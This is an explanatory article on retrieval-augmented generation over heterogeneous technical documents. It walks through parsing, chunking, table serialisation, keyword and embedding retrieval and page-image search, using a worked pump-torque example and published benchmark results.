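# Retrieval-augmented generation over mixed technical data and its reliability problems

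## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what makes technical data difficult

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program that generates text and was trained on very large amounts of it. Before the model answers, other software searches a chosen collection of documents and gives the model the question along with the passages that look most useful. The collection may be a set of maintenance manuals, a national standard, thousands of scientific papers or a company's equipment database.

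A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training. Individual facts are hard to correct or add there, and the model cannot reliably identify the source of an answer. It may also produce a fluent but unsupported statement, which researchers call a hallucination. A plant's own manual for its pumps was probably never in the training text. Keeping the knowledge in a separate collection helps with all of these problems in principle, because an engineer can replace a file and a reader can open the page that the answer cites.

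Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system searched 21 million short Wikipedia passages and passed the best few to a text-writing model. They trained the search and writing components together.

In an invented example, a technician needs the bolt torque for pump P-204B, meaning how hard to tighten the bolts, in newton-metres (N·m). Clause 7.3.2 of the manual refers to Table 12, which gives 95 N·m for operating temperatures up to 80 °C and 85 N·m above that. A footnote reduces the value by 10% for lubricated threads. The manual does not record which conditions apply to this pump, but the plant's asset database lists it as running at 120 °C with lubricated threads. The answer is therefore 85 × 0.9 = 76.5 N·m, which appears in none of the sources. A superseded revision of the manual, still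 on the server, gives 90 N·m.

The wrong answers here all look reasonable. Someone who overlooks the footnote gets 85 N·m, and someone who applies it but overlooks the temperature gets 85.5 N·m.

### From source file to answer

*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) divides retrieval-augmented generation into an offline part, which builds a searchable index, and an online part, which runs for every question. Each step from source file to answer is a pipeline stage. The paper's outline starts with documents that software can already read, but technical files usually need two stages before they reach that point.

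Parsing turns a file or scan into text, tables, formulas and figures that software can index. For scanned pages, this includes optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text, layout and tables from page images. Parsing methods vary a good deal, but in the pump example they all have to keep 95 and 85 in the right rows of Table 12 and the footnote attached.

Chunking then cuts the material into chunks, pieces that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia every 100 words. On the pump manual, that rule could leave Table 12 in one chunk and its footnote in the next. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead followed the structure of the United States manual on road signs and signals. It cut each section by paragraph and stored every chunk with its heading, its page number and the figures, tables and sections it refers to. That produced 5,705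 chunks from 678 sections.

Indexing prepares the chunks for search. For one kind of search, a model converts each chunk, whether text or image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar chunks have embeddings that lie close together. Another kind of search needs only a record of which words occur in which chunk.

Retrieval happens when a question arrives. Dense retrieval embeds the question too and finds the chunks whose embeddings lie closest to it, often by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Keyword retrieval ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, with rare words counting more. Its usual formula, BM25, adds up one term for each shared word:

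score = Σ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and L_avg is the average chunk length. IDF is a weight that is larger for words that are rarer in the collection, and the designer sets the constants k and b. The fraction levels off as f grows, so a tenth repetition adds much less than the first, and it adjusts for length so that long chunks don't score higher just because they contain more words. A string like "P-204B" is rare, so BM25 should rank the asset record high. The string doesn't help BM25 find Table 12 if the table never names the pump.

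A second model, called a reranker, then scores the retrieved chunks against the question and reorders them, and only the top ones go to the next stage. When Azad and colleagues removed the reranker from their system, its overall score fell from 88.08 to 83.43 out of 100, while removing either of two other components lowered it by less than a quarter of a point.

The system gives the remaining retrieved material, called the context, to the generator along with the question. The generator is the language model that writes the answer. Some pipelines then check the answer. The one from Azad and colleagues looks up every section, figure and table that the answer cites and rejects citations to items that do not exist. This check catches invented clause numbers, but not real clauses cited for something they do not contain.

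### What "heterogeneous" covers

A technical collection mixes prose with numbered clauses, tables, formulas and drawings, and some pages may exist only as scans. It also contains database records, sensor readings and several revisions of the same document.

Much of the meaning in this material lies outside the running text. The "85" in Table 12 can't be interpreted without its row and column headings, and a formula depends on symbols that the document may define many pages earlier. Azad and colleagues point out that a single drawing in the road-sign manual can contain several signs, arrows and signal faces, each with its own defined meaning and conditions of use. A search over captions misses most of that information. The manual also labels each provision as Standard, Guidance, Option or Support, so two similar sentences can differ in whether an engineer must comply.

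Finding the right record in a database depends on the table's schema (which columns it has) and on how tables join to one another. *SAGE* (2026), a system for searching mixed collections, takes both into account. Text collections, relational tables and graph databases also use different query languages. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2026) observe in *OmniRetrieval* that existing retrievers work on one such source at a time and so cannot search the others.

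*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou et al., 2026) describes industrial plants where free-text work orders, meter readings and engineering knowledge about failures are stored separately. Names in the measuring systems are inconsistent, and the links between a sensor and the machine it measures are often partial or ambiguous. The 120 °C reading is useful only if the software can tell that it belongs to pump P-204B. Practitioners reported that reviewing one asset takes roughly 20 to 30 minutes, mostly spent collecting records from different systems.

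### Why one answer needs several pieces

Writers of standards deliberately avoid repetition. Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSpecs*, studied the specifications for 5G mobile networks, which run to thousands of pages per release. A clause in one specification may define a feature but leave key operating conditions to another specification, which it cites by number. The cited clause may not resemble the question, so a similarity search can find the definition and miss the conditions. Their system therefore extracts the clause numbers from the passages it has found, fetches those clauses, and repeats this up to a set depth.

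*XL-DocBench* (2026) shows how widely evidence can be spread in long professional documents. It contains 1,519 questions about documents with a median length of 211 pages, and human experts marked the pages that each answer needs. In overlapping groups, 72.6% of the questions needed more than one page, 36.6% involved a table, chart or figure, and 10.9% drew on several documents. These shares are probably higher than a help desk would see, since the benchmark was built by searching for questions with scattered evidence and then removing the easier ones. Only 274 of the questions concern technical documents, but the pump question, with its table, footnote and database record, would fit in the benchmark.

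Answers based on partial evidence tend to be incomplete. Azad and colleagues found that their best-scoring model lost points mostly for omitting definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, and less often for reaching fundamentally wrong conclusions. In the pump case, however, omitting one exception is enough to give the wrong torque.

Revisions cause another problem, because a retrieved passage can look perfect but describe the wrong version. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a software library. Version 2.1 added a setting that one component lacked in version 2.0. When asked for the setting's default value in version 2.0, a standard pipeline ranked the 2.0 page last of seven and filled the context with pages about later versions. The pages are nearly identical, and the version number is too small a part of the text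 to change the embedding much. Plain RAG correctly answered between 34% and 58% of 869 questions about software documentation, depending on the generator. The set is deliberately weighted towards questions that depend on the version, so these results don't estimate everyday error rates.

Lewis and colleagues found that answers follow the index closely. They asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date. When the copy matched the date they asked about, the system named the right leader about 70% of the time. With the 2016 copy, it was right about the 2018 leaders only 4% of the time. They present this as an advantage, since replacing the index updates the answers without new training. But if a plant doesn't replace its index after a torque specification changes, the system will keep returning the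 old value.

### Relevance, sufficiency, grounding and correctness

Clause 7.3.2 is relevant to the technician's question because it deals with the right bolts, but it does not give enough information to tighten them. Relevance here is a property of a passage, though usage varies in the literature. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) uses the word for how well an answer satisfies the user.

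Context is sufficient when it contains everything needed to answer the question, not just related material. For the pump, that means the current table with its footnote, plus the asset record. Under the formal test in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), context is sufficient if some answer would be plausible given the information in it. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory context fails. The test doesn't require an answer key, so it can be used on live questions. By design, context can pass even if the answer it contains is wrong.

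That choice causes problems for technical documents. If parsing drops the footnote and leaves no sign of it, the remaining table and the asset record still make 85 N·m a plausible answer, so the context passes the formal test even though it lacks needed information. A context with only the superseded revision also passes. If the context includes both revisions, it contradicts itself and fails, though a line marking one of them as superseded would probably fix it.

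Other measures of sufficiency are much looser. Azad and colleagues report "evidence sufficiency" of 93.3%, but their formula gives credit when the retrieved material includes at least one relevant chunk, one required page, or one required figure or table, so retrieving Clause 7.3.2 alone would be enough. This is closer to a measure of relevance, and it doesn't show how often the generator received the full set of evidence.

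A system can also decline to answer (abstention) when evidence is missing or unclear. Without the asset record, a useful refusal would list the operating temperature and the state of the threads as missing.

An answer is grounded if the supplied sources support every claim in it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test this by putting "According to" and the source in front of a statement and asking whether a reader would affirm the result. They allow reasoning over several sources, including arithmetic, so 76.5 N·m can be grounded even though no document contains the number. Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's answers, for such checks. How well its scores match human judgement is a separate problem.

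Correctness means that the answer is true, whatever the supplied sources say. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging this and leave source quality to other measures. An answer of 90 N·m is grounded if the sentence "According to the superseded manual, the torque is 90 N·m" is true. But the answer is still wrong, and a technician who follows it will tighten the bolts about 18% too hard.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that an answer can also be correct while its citations do not support it. An example would be answering 76.5 N·m and citing only clause 7.3.2. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably because the generator had learned the fact in training. Without such a passage, a correct answer about a private plant's pump would take luck.

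A model can produce an answer from its prior knowledge and then attach a matching source, so a citation that supports the answer does not prove that the model used the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that for up to 57% of citations, the model did not genuinely rely on the cited document.

Several kinds of evidence help show how often these errors reach an answer and which stage they come from. Theoretical work identifies limits on what retrieval can find and describes how errors accumulate. In controlled experiments, researchers damage documents before indexing or change the passages given to the generator. In other studies, they trace wrong answers back to a stage. Benchmarks and systems in use show how the whole pipeline performs on engineering and scientific material.

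## Turning documents, tables and drawings into searchable records

Ingestion covers the offline stages, from source file to searchable chunk. Suppose the pump manual exists only as scanned pages, so the software starts with pixels. If the software loses the link between a torque value and its unit, temperature range or footnote, later stages can't recover that link unless the system also kept an image of the page.

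### Reading a page

A step-by-step parser starts with layout detection, in which a model draws boxes around the parts of the page and labels each one as a heading, paragraph, table, figure, caption or footer. Text recognition then reads the characters in each box. A PDF from a word processor already contains its characters and can skip recognition, but it may store them out of reading order. The parser also has to put the boxes in order, which is a separate task. On a two-column page, a mistake in that order can attach a warning to the wrong instruction.

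Even tiny recognition errors can matter. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a benchmark study of document parsers, reports that one parser changed a shipping total from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00, although it correctly copied the same amount where the page spelled it out in words. Another parser read the thickness notation "δ3–δ50" as "53-550".

For tables, the parser must also work out which cells share a row or column and which ones span several. One parser in the study left the amount, $3,845.00, out of a total row and extended the neighbouring label across the empty space. Parsers usually write formulas in LaTeX, a text notation for mathematics. One parser turned a subscript t into a division by t. The result of such an error can still be valid LaTeX, so a syntax check wouldn't reveal it.

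For a figure, the parser cuts out the picture and attaches the caption. It also records metadata, such as the page number and the section path, which is the chain of headings above a passage. For clause 7.3.2, the path might be "Maintenance > Bolted joints > 7.3.2".

The revision often appears only on the title page or in the footer, so the software has to copy it onto every chunk, and a parser that discards footers may lose it. The old pump manual also doesn't include the fact that a later one replaced it, because it was current when the manufacturer issued it, so that information has to come from another source, such as the plant's document register. Once each chunk carries a revision and a status, the search can exclude the 90 N·m value before ranking.

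### Three families of parser

Multi-step tools use separate components for layout and recognition. *OCRVerse* (2026) lists Marker and PP-StructureV3 as multi-step tools. An end-to-end OCR model is a single model trained to transcribe a whole page image in one pass. General vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can do this too, along with many other tasks. These categories overlap, since newer multi-step tools often use a small vision-language model for recognition.

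*MDPBench* (2026) reports the usual objections to the first two families, as raised by the developers of a parser called MonkeyOCR. Errors accumulate when several tools work in a chain, while a model that handles a full page at once can be slow and may hallucinate text. A multi-step tool at least leaves boxes that an engineer can inspect. If an end-to-end model writes a plausible sentence that isn't on the page, its output may not reveal the error.

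*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* compares 58 parsers on 1,475 pages, each in three versions: a clean image, one with simulated damage such as uneven lighting, and a real photograph, screenshot or similar recapture. The overall score is the average of three parts, each out of 100, for text, formulas and tables. The best parser averaged 79.69 over the three versions and the mean was 63.84. All three families did worse on the poorer images:

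| Family | Parsers tested | Points lost with simulated damage | Points lost on real recaptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step tools | 13 | 5.17 | 14.23 |
| End-to-end OCR models | 19 | 4.14 | 12.99 |
| General vision-language models | 26 | 1.84 | 9.30 |

End-to-end models had the best average scores for text and reading order, while general models led on formulas and tables, which favours general models for a collection of poor scans full of tables. But scores vary a lot within each family, and TeleOCR, a multi-step system, had the best score of all on clean pages (87.16). General models also make odd mistakes. Gemini-3.1-Pro read a clearly legible +11% as 112% on a damaged image, after reading it correctly on the clean one.

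The best parsers score almost 97 on OmniDocBench v1.6, a widely used set of 1,651 pages, according to the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), but scores depend heavily on the choice of pages. GLM-OCR, a multi-step parser, scores 95.22 on OmniDocBench according to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), 85.08 on a harder variant called Wild-OmniDocBench, and 68.65 on the clean pages of *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*. The scoring methods are related but may not be identical. The pages in the last benchmark were newly generated, partly to make them less likely to appear in parsers' training data. They are not real engineering documents, so none of these figures predicts very well how a parser would do on a plant's own scans.

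A high score is also weak evidence that individual numbers are correct. The text score is based on the number of character edits needed to correct a page, so one wrong digit in a torque value affects it no more than a typing error in a heading.

### Table 12 in Markdown and in HTML

After finding the cells, the parser has to write the table as a string of text, a step called serialisation. Suppose that the printed Table 12 gives each torque in newton-metres and in pound-feet (lbf·ft), with one merged header, "Bolt torque†", above both columns. A direct conversion to Markdown, a light text format, might look like this:

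```
| Operating temperature | Bolt torque† | |
| --- | --- | --- |
| | N·m | lbf·ft |
| Up to 80 °C | 95 | 70 |
| Above 80 °C | 85 | 63 |

† Reduce by 10% for lubricated threads.
```

The same table in HTML, the format of web pages, is longer:

```
<table>
  <thead>
    <tr><th rowspan="2">Operating temperature</th>
        <th colspan="2">Bolt torque†</th></tr>
    <tr><th>N·m</th><th>lbf·ft</th></tr>
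  </thead>
  <tbody>
    <tr><td>Up to 80 °C</td><td>95</td><td>70</td></tr>
    <tr><td>Above 80 °C</td><td>85</td><td>63</td></tr>
  </tbody>
  <tfoot>
    <tr><td colspan="3">† Reduce by 10% for lubricated threads.</td></tr>
  </tfoot>
</table>
```

GitHub's Markdown specification allows only one header row per table, so the units have become the first row of data and the 63 sits under an empty heading. HTML keeps the arrangement because "colspan" records that the header covers two columns. A Markdown converter could avoid this problem by naming the columns "Bolt torque† (N·m)" and "Bolt torque† (lbf·ft)", which would lose the grouping but keep the meaning.

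In Markdown, the blank line before the footnote ends the table, so the footnote becomes an ordinary paragraph. Without the blank line, it would become another table row with two empty cells, which looks wrong but keeps the note beside the torques. HTML has a table footer that can hold the note, provided the parser recognises the line as a note. In both formats, only the matching † connects the note to the values.

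Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, found little difference in how well language models read Markdown and HTML tables. Across five models and 1,089 synthetic tables, average accuracy was 0.810 with Markdown and 0.812 with HTML, but the HTML tables took 392 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes), compared with 217 for Markdown. The test may understate the difference in accuracy because the researchers kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer, which would tend to remove questions about confusing tables.

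Studies on other data had similar results. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found similar accuracy for the two formats on long documents. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 AI agents gave more correct answers with HTML, but two Claude models did substantially better with a form of Markdown that keeps the header hierarchy. Preserving the header text and the footnote probably matters more than the choice of format.

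### Cutting text into chunks

Fixed-length chunking ignores the content. If W is the chunk length and S is the step from one start to the next, chunk i covers words (i − 1)S + 1 to (i − 1)S + W, and neighbouring chunks share W − S words. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) used 150 words with an overlap of 15, so each chunk began 135 words after the last. In the pump manual, a cut could fall like this:

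```
Chunk 118 (end):
| Up to 80 °C | 95 | 70 |
| Above 80 °C | 85 | 63 |

Chunk 119 (start):
† Reduce by 10% for lubricated threads.
7.3.3 Check the coupling alignment before restarting the pump.
```

Chunk 119 contains neither "bolt" nor "torque", so a question about bolt torque may well retrieve only chunk 118 and produce the answer 85 N·m. An overlap of 128 characters would fix this case, because it would repeat nearly all of this small table in chunk 119. With a forty-row table, it would repeat only the last few rows, without their headings.

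Structure-aware chunking cuts at headings instead. It would keep clause 7.3.2, Table 12 and the note together if they were all under the same heading and the parser recognised it. Recursive chunking is a compromise that splits at paragraph breaks first, then at line breaks and spaces, until each piece is short enough.

Chunking by meaning compares the embeddings of neighbouring passages and starts a new chunk where their similarity falls below a threshold. Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, define it as

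sim(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) = f(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ₊₁) / (‖f(xᵢ)‖ ‖f(xᵢ₊₁)‖) < θ

where f(x) is the embedding of passage x, and they set θ to 0.6 in one version. This sounds more intelligent than counting words, but it could easily cut in the same bad place. A row of torque values and a sentence about lubricated threads don't look much alike, even though one changes the other.

Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, compared four chunking methods on 60 documents from their employer, Nigeria LNG. Human annotators judged which retrieved chunks were relevant to 60 questions. One measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of question scores that are 1 if the first relevant chunk is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. Structure-aware chunking scored 0.644, recursive 0.589, fixed-length 0.575 and meaning-based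 0.557.

The ranking changed on F1, which balances the share of retrieved chunks that are relevant against the share of relevant chunks that are retrieved. Over the top five results, recursive chunking scored 0.184, fixed-length 0.183 and structure-aware 0.152. Chunk length complicates both comparisons, because a longer chunk is more likely to contain something relevant. Structure-aware chunking, which cuts at headings, produced 911 chunks, while fixed-length chunking produced 4,014, so the structure-aware chunks were much longer on average.

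Shaukat and colleagues tested 36 methods on six subjects and also found that splitting text along the document's own structure worked better. Groups of two paragraphs scored about 0.459 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, while fixed-length character chunks scored below 0.244. But the fixed chunks were only 100 characters long, about one sentence, so the result is weak evidence against fixed-length chunks of a sensible size. The best method also varied by subject. Paragraph groups did best in law and mathematics, and chunks of varying length did best in physics, biology and health.

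A system can also use parent-child chunking, which divides each large chunk into small ones and searches those. It can then give the generator the large chunk that contains the match. In the pump example, the generator would receive the footnote along with the row.

### Figures, drawings and CAD files

A system can store a figure as an image or as a description that a vision-language model writes during ingestion. A description works with ordinary text search and with a generator that can't read images. But the model writes it before anyone has asked a question, so it may leave out details that people need later. For example, a description of a pump curve's general trend won't help someone who needs the pressure at a particular flow.

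Storing a table or drawing as an image preserves whatever detail the resolution allows and postpones interpreting it until someone asks a question. The generator must then be able to read images, and the search needs something to match, such as a caption, an embedding of the picture or a whole page image. Images don't always use more tokens than text. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens*, pictures of financial tables, compressed to 64 tokens each, used 8–35% fewer tokens than Markdown with two of the models, and accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 8.5 points higher. Other models showed more of a trade-off between token use and accuracy.

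Engineering drawings are harder because much of their information isn't text. A piping and instrumentation diagram shows a plant's pipes, valves and instruments as symbols joined by lines. OCR can extract a pump's label, such as "P-204B", but not the line that shows which valve isolates the pump. In Taiwo and Yusoff's study, all four chunking methods did badly on these diagrams, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.049 to 0.106. The researchers note that the small number of diagrams also limited the scores any method could reach. They point to work that represents a diagram as a graph, with equipment as points and pipes as links, so that software can follow the connections.

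A CAD (computer-aided design) file stores a part's shape as coordinates, curves and surfaces, sometimes with a part number and material attached. Text extraction can find the part number, but not an unrecorded clearance between two parts, which has to be calculated from the geometry. Exporting the file as a picture makes it viewable but loses the exact coordinates. To answer questions about such measurements, a pipeline has to keep the original file and include a program that can measure it.

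### Database tables and sensor readings

For the asset database, the software can either turn each row into text during ingestion or leave the data in place and query it when a user asks a question.

The pump's record might become the sentence "Pump P-204B runs at 120 °C and has lubricated threads," which ordinary search can find alongside the manual. One variant writes each row as JSON, a format in which every value carries its column name. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found slightly higher accuracy with JSON than with formats that list the headings once, but the JSON text was longer. Both versions are copies, so they go out of date when someone edits the database. Retrieval also returns only a fixed number of chunks. If the technician asks how many pumps run above 80 °C and the system passes on only ten of 300 records, the generator can't count the rest.

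A query to the live database can count and filter records and return the current value. But a query that joins two tables on the wrong identifier may return another pump's temperature, and the result will look just as valid as the correct one. Explanations in free-text notes are also hard to find with exact queries.

Turning every sensor reading into a sentence is hardly possible, since one reading a minute makes 525,600 a year. Software has to summarise the series instead, and the summary can hide important facts. A pump that runs at 120 °C half the time and stands idle at 36 °C the other half has an average temperature of 78 °C, which corresponds to the 95 N·m row of Table 12. A query could retrieve the running temperature, but only if the person or model writing it excludes the idle periods.

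### Two designs that write descriptions in advance

*LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Sobhan and Haque, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns tables and pictures into prose. It runs OCR on scanned documents, and an object detector finds the tables and pictures on each page. The software converts each table to HTML, and a language model, Gemma-2-9b, describes it row by row, with instructions to mention every number. A vision-language model describes the pictures. The pipeline then indexes the original text and both sets of descriptions together in 512-token chunks. A search fetches ten chunks, and a fine-tuned version of Gemma picks the best three and writes the answer.

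On 50 questions, 35 of them from technical documents, the pipeline scored 94% for faithfulness, a measure of how well the retrieved context supports the answer, with one evaluation tool and 96% with another. Both tools relied on an LLM judge. The comparison with a plain pipeline covers only five questions, one of them about a table. Average faithfulness was 0.87 for the new pipeline and 0.56 for the plain one. On the table question, the new pipeline scored only 0.5 and the plain one 0. The judge gave both pipelines full marks for the context they retrieved for that question, so the plain one apparently found the table but failed to extract the answer from it. The new design also added a reranker and fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

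One of the paper's examples shows a risk in this method. A table of cable insulation has columns headed "k" and "tan δ", and the generated description defines k as thermal conductivity. It is almost certainly the dielectric constant, an electrical property, because tan δ measures electrical loss and the value of 2.3 listed for polyethylene fits a dielectric constant. The description gives every number correctly but names the wrong quantity. Sobhan and Haque expect the reranker to rank the description above the original table because the description is clearer. An answer that repeated the mistake would then count as faithful, since the retrieved text supports it.

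*Beyond Alternative Text* (Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, 2026) describes a system designed to let blind readers ask questions about scientific papers on an ordinary laptop, without an internet connection. An institution therefore pays once for a large model to process each paper, and a small local model answers from the stored results.

During preparation, the large model receives the complete PDF and lists its figures, tables, equations and other elements. A separate request for each element produces a summary, a detailed description, data rows, individual numerical facts and page references. Every row and fact becomes its own searchable record, with one text for the search to match and another for the answering model to read. For the 16-page article on the first detection of gravitational waves, this produced 14 elements and 252 records. The record for the first black hole's mass keeps the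 value of 36 solar masses, the uncertainties of +5 and −4, and their 90% credible level.

The software checks that the records have the required fields and agree with one another. It doesn't compare any value with the original paper, so the same wrong number could appear in every file undetected. The package also stores a digital fingerprint of the PDF, which would show whether the file has changed but not whether a newer revision has replaced it.

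Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer tried four small models, with 0.8 to 1.7 billion parameters, on two papers. Each paper had nine test conditions worth two points each. The models scored 4 to 13 out of 18 on one paper and 5 to 12 on the other. Some of the lost points came from timeouts, and others from a guard that rejects any number missing from both the question and the records. In other cases the model had the right record but misread it. For instance, one record put velocity on a graph's left axis and separation on the right, and the model swapped them.

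The material supplied to the models was also sometimes wrong. In one condition, two prewritten sentences replaced the search, but they had the same two axes swapped. A model that followed them could earn only partial credit, and all four models scored one point out of two.

Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer did not compare the detailed records with the plain text of the papers, so their study doesn't show whether the records improved the answers. They acknowledge this and point out that preparing the records moves some errors to an earlier stage, where one mistaken record can mislead every later reader.

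## Finding evidence across text, tables, page images and databases

At the retrieval stage, the software has to pick a few records out of thousands. For the question about pump P-204B, it needs clause 7.3.2, Table 12 with its footnote, and the pump's database row. These look very different, and a search method that easily finds one can miss the others.

### Keyword scores and embedding scores

In BM25, the IDF weight for rare words does most of the work with part numbers. A common definition is

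IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of chunks in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 10,000 chunks. If "P-204B" occurs in 3 of them, its weight is about 8.0, and if "bolt" occurs in 800, its weight is about 2.5. In a chunk of average length, with k at the common setting of 1.2, a single "P-204B" adds 8.0 to the score and ten repetitions of "bolt" add only 5.0. The match has to be exact, though. A record that spells the tag "P204B" gains nothing unless the software standardises the spelling first.

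Dense retrieval usually ranks chunks by their cosine similarity to the question. It can match "bolt torque" to a passage about tightening fasteners, which BM25 would miss. But the embedding may barely reflect a detail that changes the answer, such as a PyTorch version number.

Numerals have the same problem. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 synthetic questions about finance, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passed if its embedding of the right answer was closer to the question than its embedding of the wrong one. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 62% for numbers like 0.8 and exactly 50% for four-digit integers.

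Deng and colleagues think the main reason is training, which rewards a model for placing texts with similar overall meaning close together. Two sentences about the same shareholder have nearly the same overall meaning even if the percentages differ. Models also split long numbers into pieces, so "1,100" may become "1", a comma and "100". Writing the numbers out as words helped only slightly. Removing the surrounding context usually helped too, which suggests that models capture the subject of a sentence at the expense of its numbers.

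The study covers only numerals, but the same reasoning probably applies to other small details. "P-204A" and "P-204B" share almost all their characters. "85 N·m" and "85 lbf·ft" look alike, but the second is about a third more torque. "Lubricate the threads" and "do not lubricate the threads" are opposite instructions on the same subject. Better training might help with all of these, but the length of the embeddings also places a mathematical limit on which combinations of chunks they can retrieve.

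Sometimes a chunk contains a figure but not its unit. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, studied the 780-page accounts of an Indian state, which give amounts in lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million rupees). The unit appears only in a header, typically 13 lines above the figure. When they cut the text every 2,000 characters, 18.0% of the chunks with table figures had no unit. Copying the nearest headers into each chunk reduced this to 0.3%, but 28.9% still had no fiscal year, because the accounts give the year only once for a table that runs over many pages.

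They then asked 51 questions about the accounts. The generator answered 51.0% correctly with chunks from BM25. With dense retrieval, it answered 15.7% correctly, or 35.3% at the best settings they tried. Their embedding model was small, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026), in *ViDoRe V3*, found the opposite order on 3,099 questions about 26,000 pages from ten professional collections. They measured nDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rises when relevant pages rank near the top of the first ten results. BM25 keyword search scored 20.3 and the best text embedding model scored 51.0. However, they asked each question in six languages, while the documents are in English or French, and a German question shares few words with an English manual. Many question writers had also seen only a summary of the documents, so they may not have used the documents' wording.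 Tamang and colleagues, by contrast, asked mostly for printed figures from named rows. Keyword search therefore looks safest when users type the words that the document uses, as technicians often do with part numbers.

### Combining two rankings

Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the results. The raw scores aren't comparable, since BM25 has no upper limit and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

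score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The sum covers each list in which d appears, and the constant is usually 60. If clause 7.3.2 ranks 2nd by keyword and 9th by dense retrieval, it scores 1/62 + 1/69 = 0.0306. A distractor that ranks 40th by keyword and 1st by dense retrieval scores 1/100 + 1/61 = 0.0264, so the clause ranks higher.

The formula favors results that both methods find, so it can rank a relevant record too low if only one method finds it. The asset record contains the exact tag, but its text doesn't resemble a question about torque. If it ranks first by keyword and doesn't appear in the dense list, it scores 1/61 = 0.0164. A vaguely related chunk that ranks 50th in both lists scores 2/110 = 0.0182 and is placed above it.

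On the Indian accounts, a hybrid pipeline answered only 29.4% of the questions correctly, far fewer than BM25 alone did. Tamang and colleagues had also added a reranker to the pipeline, so the drop could have come from the fusion or the reranker. Still, the result shows that adding a weak method to a strong one can make the answers worse.

### Searching pictures of pages

Page-image retrieval skips OCR and chunking. A vision-language model embeds an image of each page, and the software compares a text question directly with those embeddings. Earlier image search used one embedding per picture, which *Argus-Retriever* (2026) notes works poorly for pages where the evidence is spread over table cells, captions and figures.

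ColPali, the model that started the current approach, instead produces an embedding for each small patch of the page and one for each token of the question. The two sides meet only when the software computes the score, hence the name "late interaction":

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For each question token, the software finds the page patch that matches it best, then adds up the scores of these matches. Suppose a question has two tokens, "torque" and "lubricated". On the page with Table 12, the table header might match "torque" at 0.8 and the footnote might match "lubricated" at 0.7, for a total of 1.5. A page with a torque table for dry threads might match at 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 1.1. The footnote raises the first page's score even though it is a tiny part of the page.

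The formula doesn't check whether the matching patches belong together. "Lubricated" could instead match an unrelated paragraph about bearings lower on the page. *Beyond Bag-of-Patches* (2026) makes the related point that this kind of scoring may give too little weight to how the parts of a page fit together.

*Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) reports that ColPali scored 81.3 on the first version of the ViDoRe benchmark, compared with 65.5 for OCR with BM25 and 66.1 for OCR with a text embedding model. That version no longer separates the best systems. *DistilVDR* (2026) reports that they now score above 90, and that a language model wrote the questions for half of the benchmark's ten datasets.

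The third version, from Loison and colleagues, is harder and includes a more careful comparison. One model, Jina-v4, can search either extracted text or page images. These are its nDCG@10 scores, with and without a reranker of the matching kind:

| Search | All ten collections | Industrial maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 50.4 | 38.4 |
| Text, then text reranker | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Page images | 57.6 | 50.4 |
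| Page images, then image reranker | 57.8 | 50.9 |

Searching page images works clearly better than searching text when no reranker is used, but text does better once results are reranked. That reversal doesn't prove that text is the better medium, because the image reranker may be the weaker product. Without a reranker, the best image model in the study scored 59.8 and ColPali only 43.1. All the text came from one extraction tool, and a worse tool would presumably favour images.

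The benchmark's annotators drew boxes around the material that supports each answer and labelled it by type, such as text, table, chart, image or mixed. The best image retriever scored lowest on questions with mixed evidence. Scores also fell as the number of relevant pages rose.

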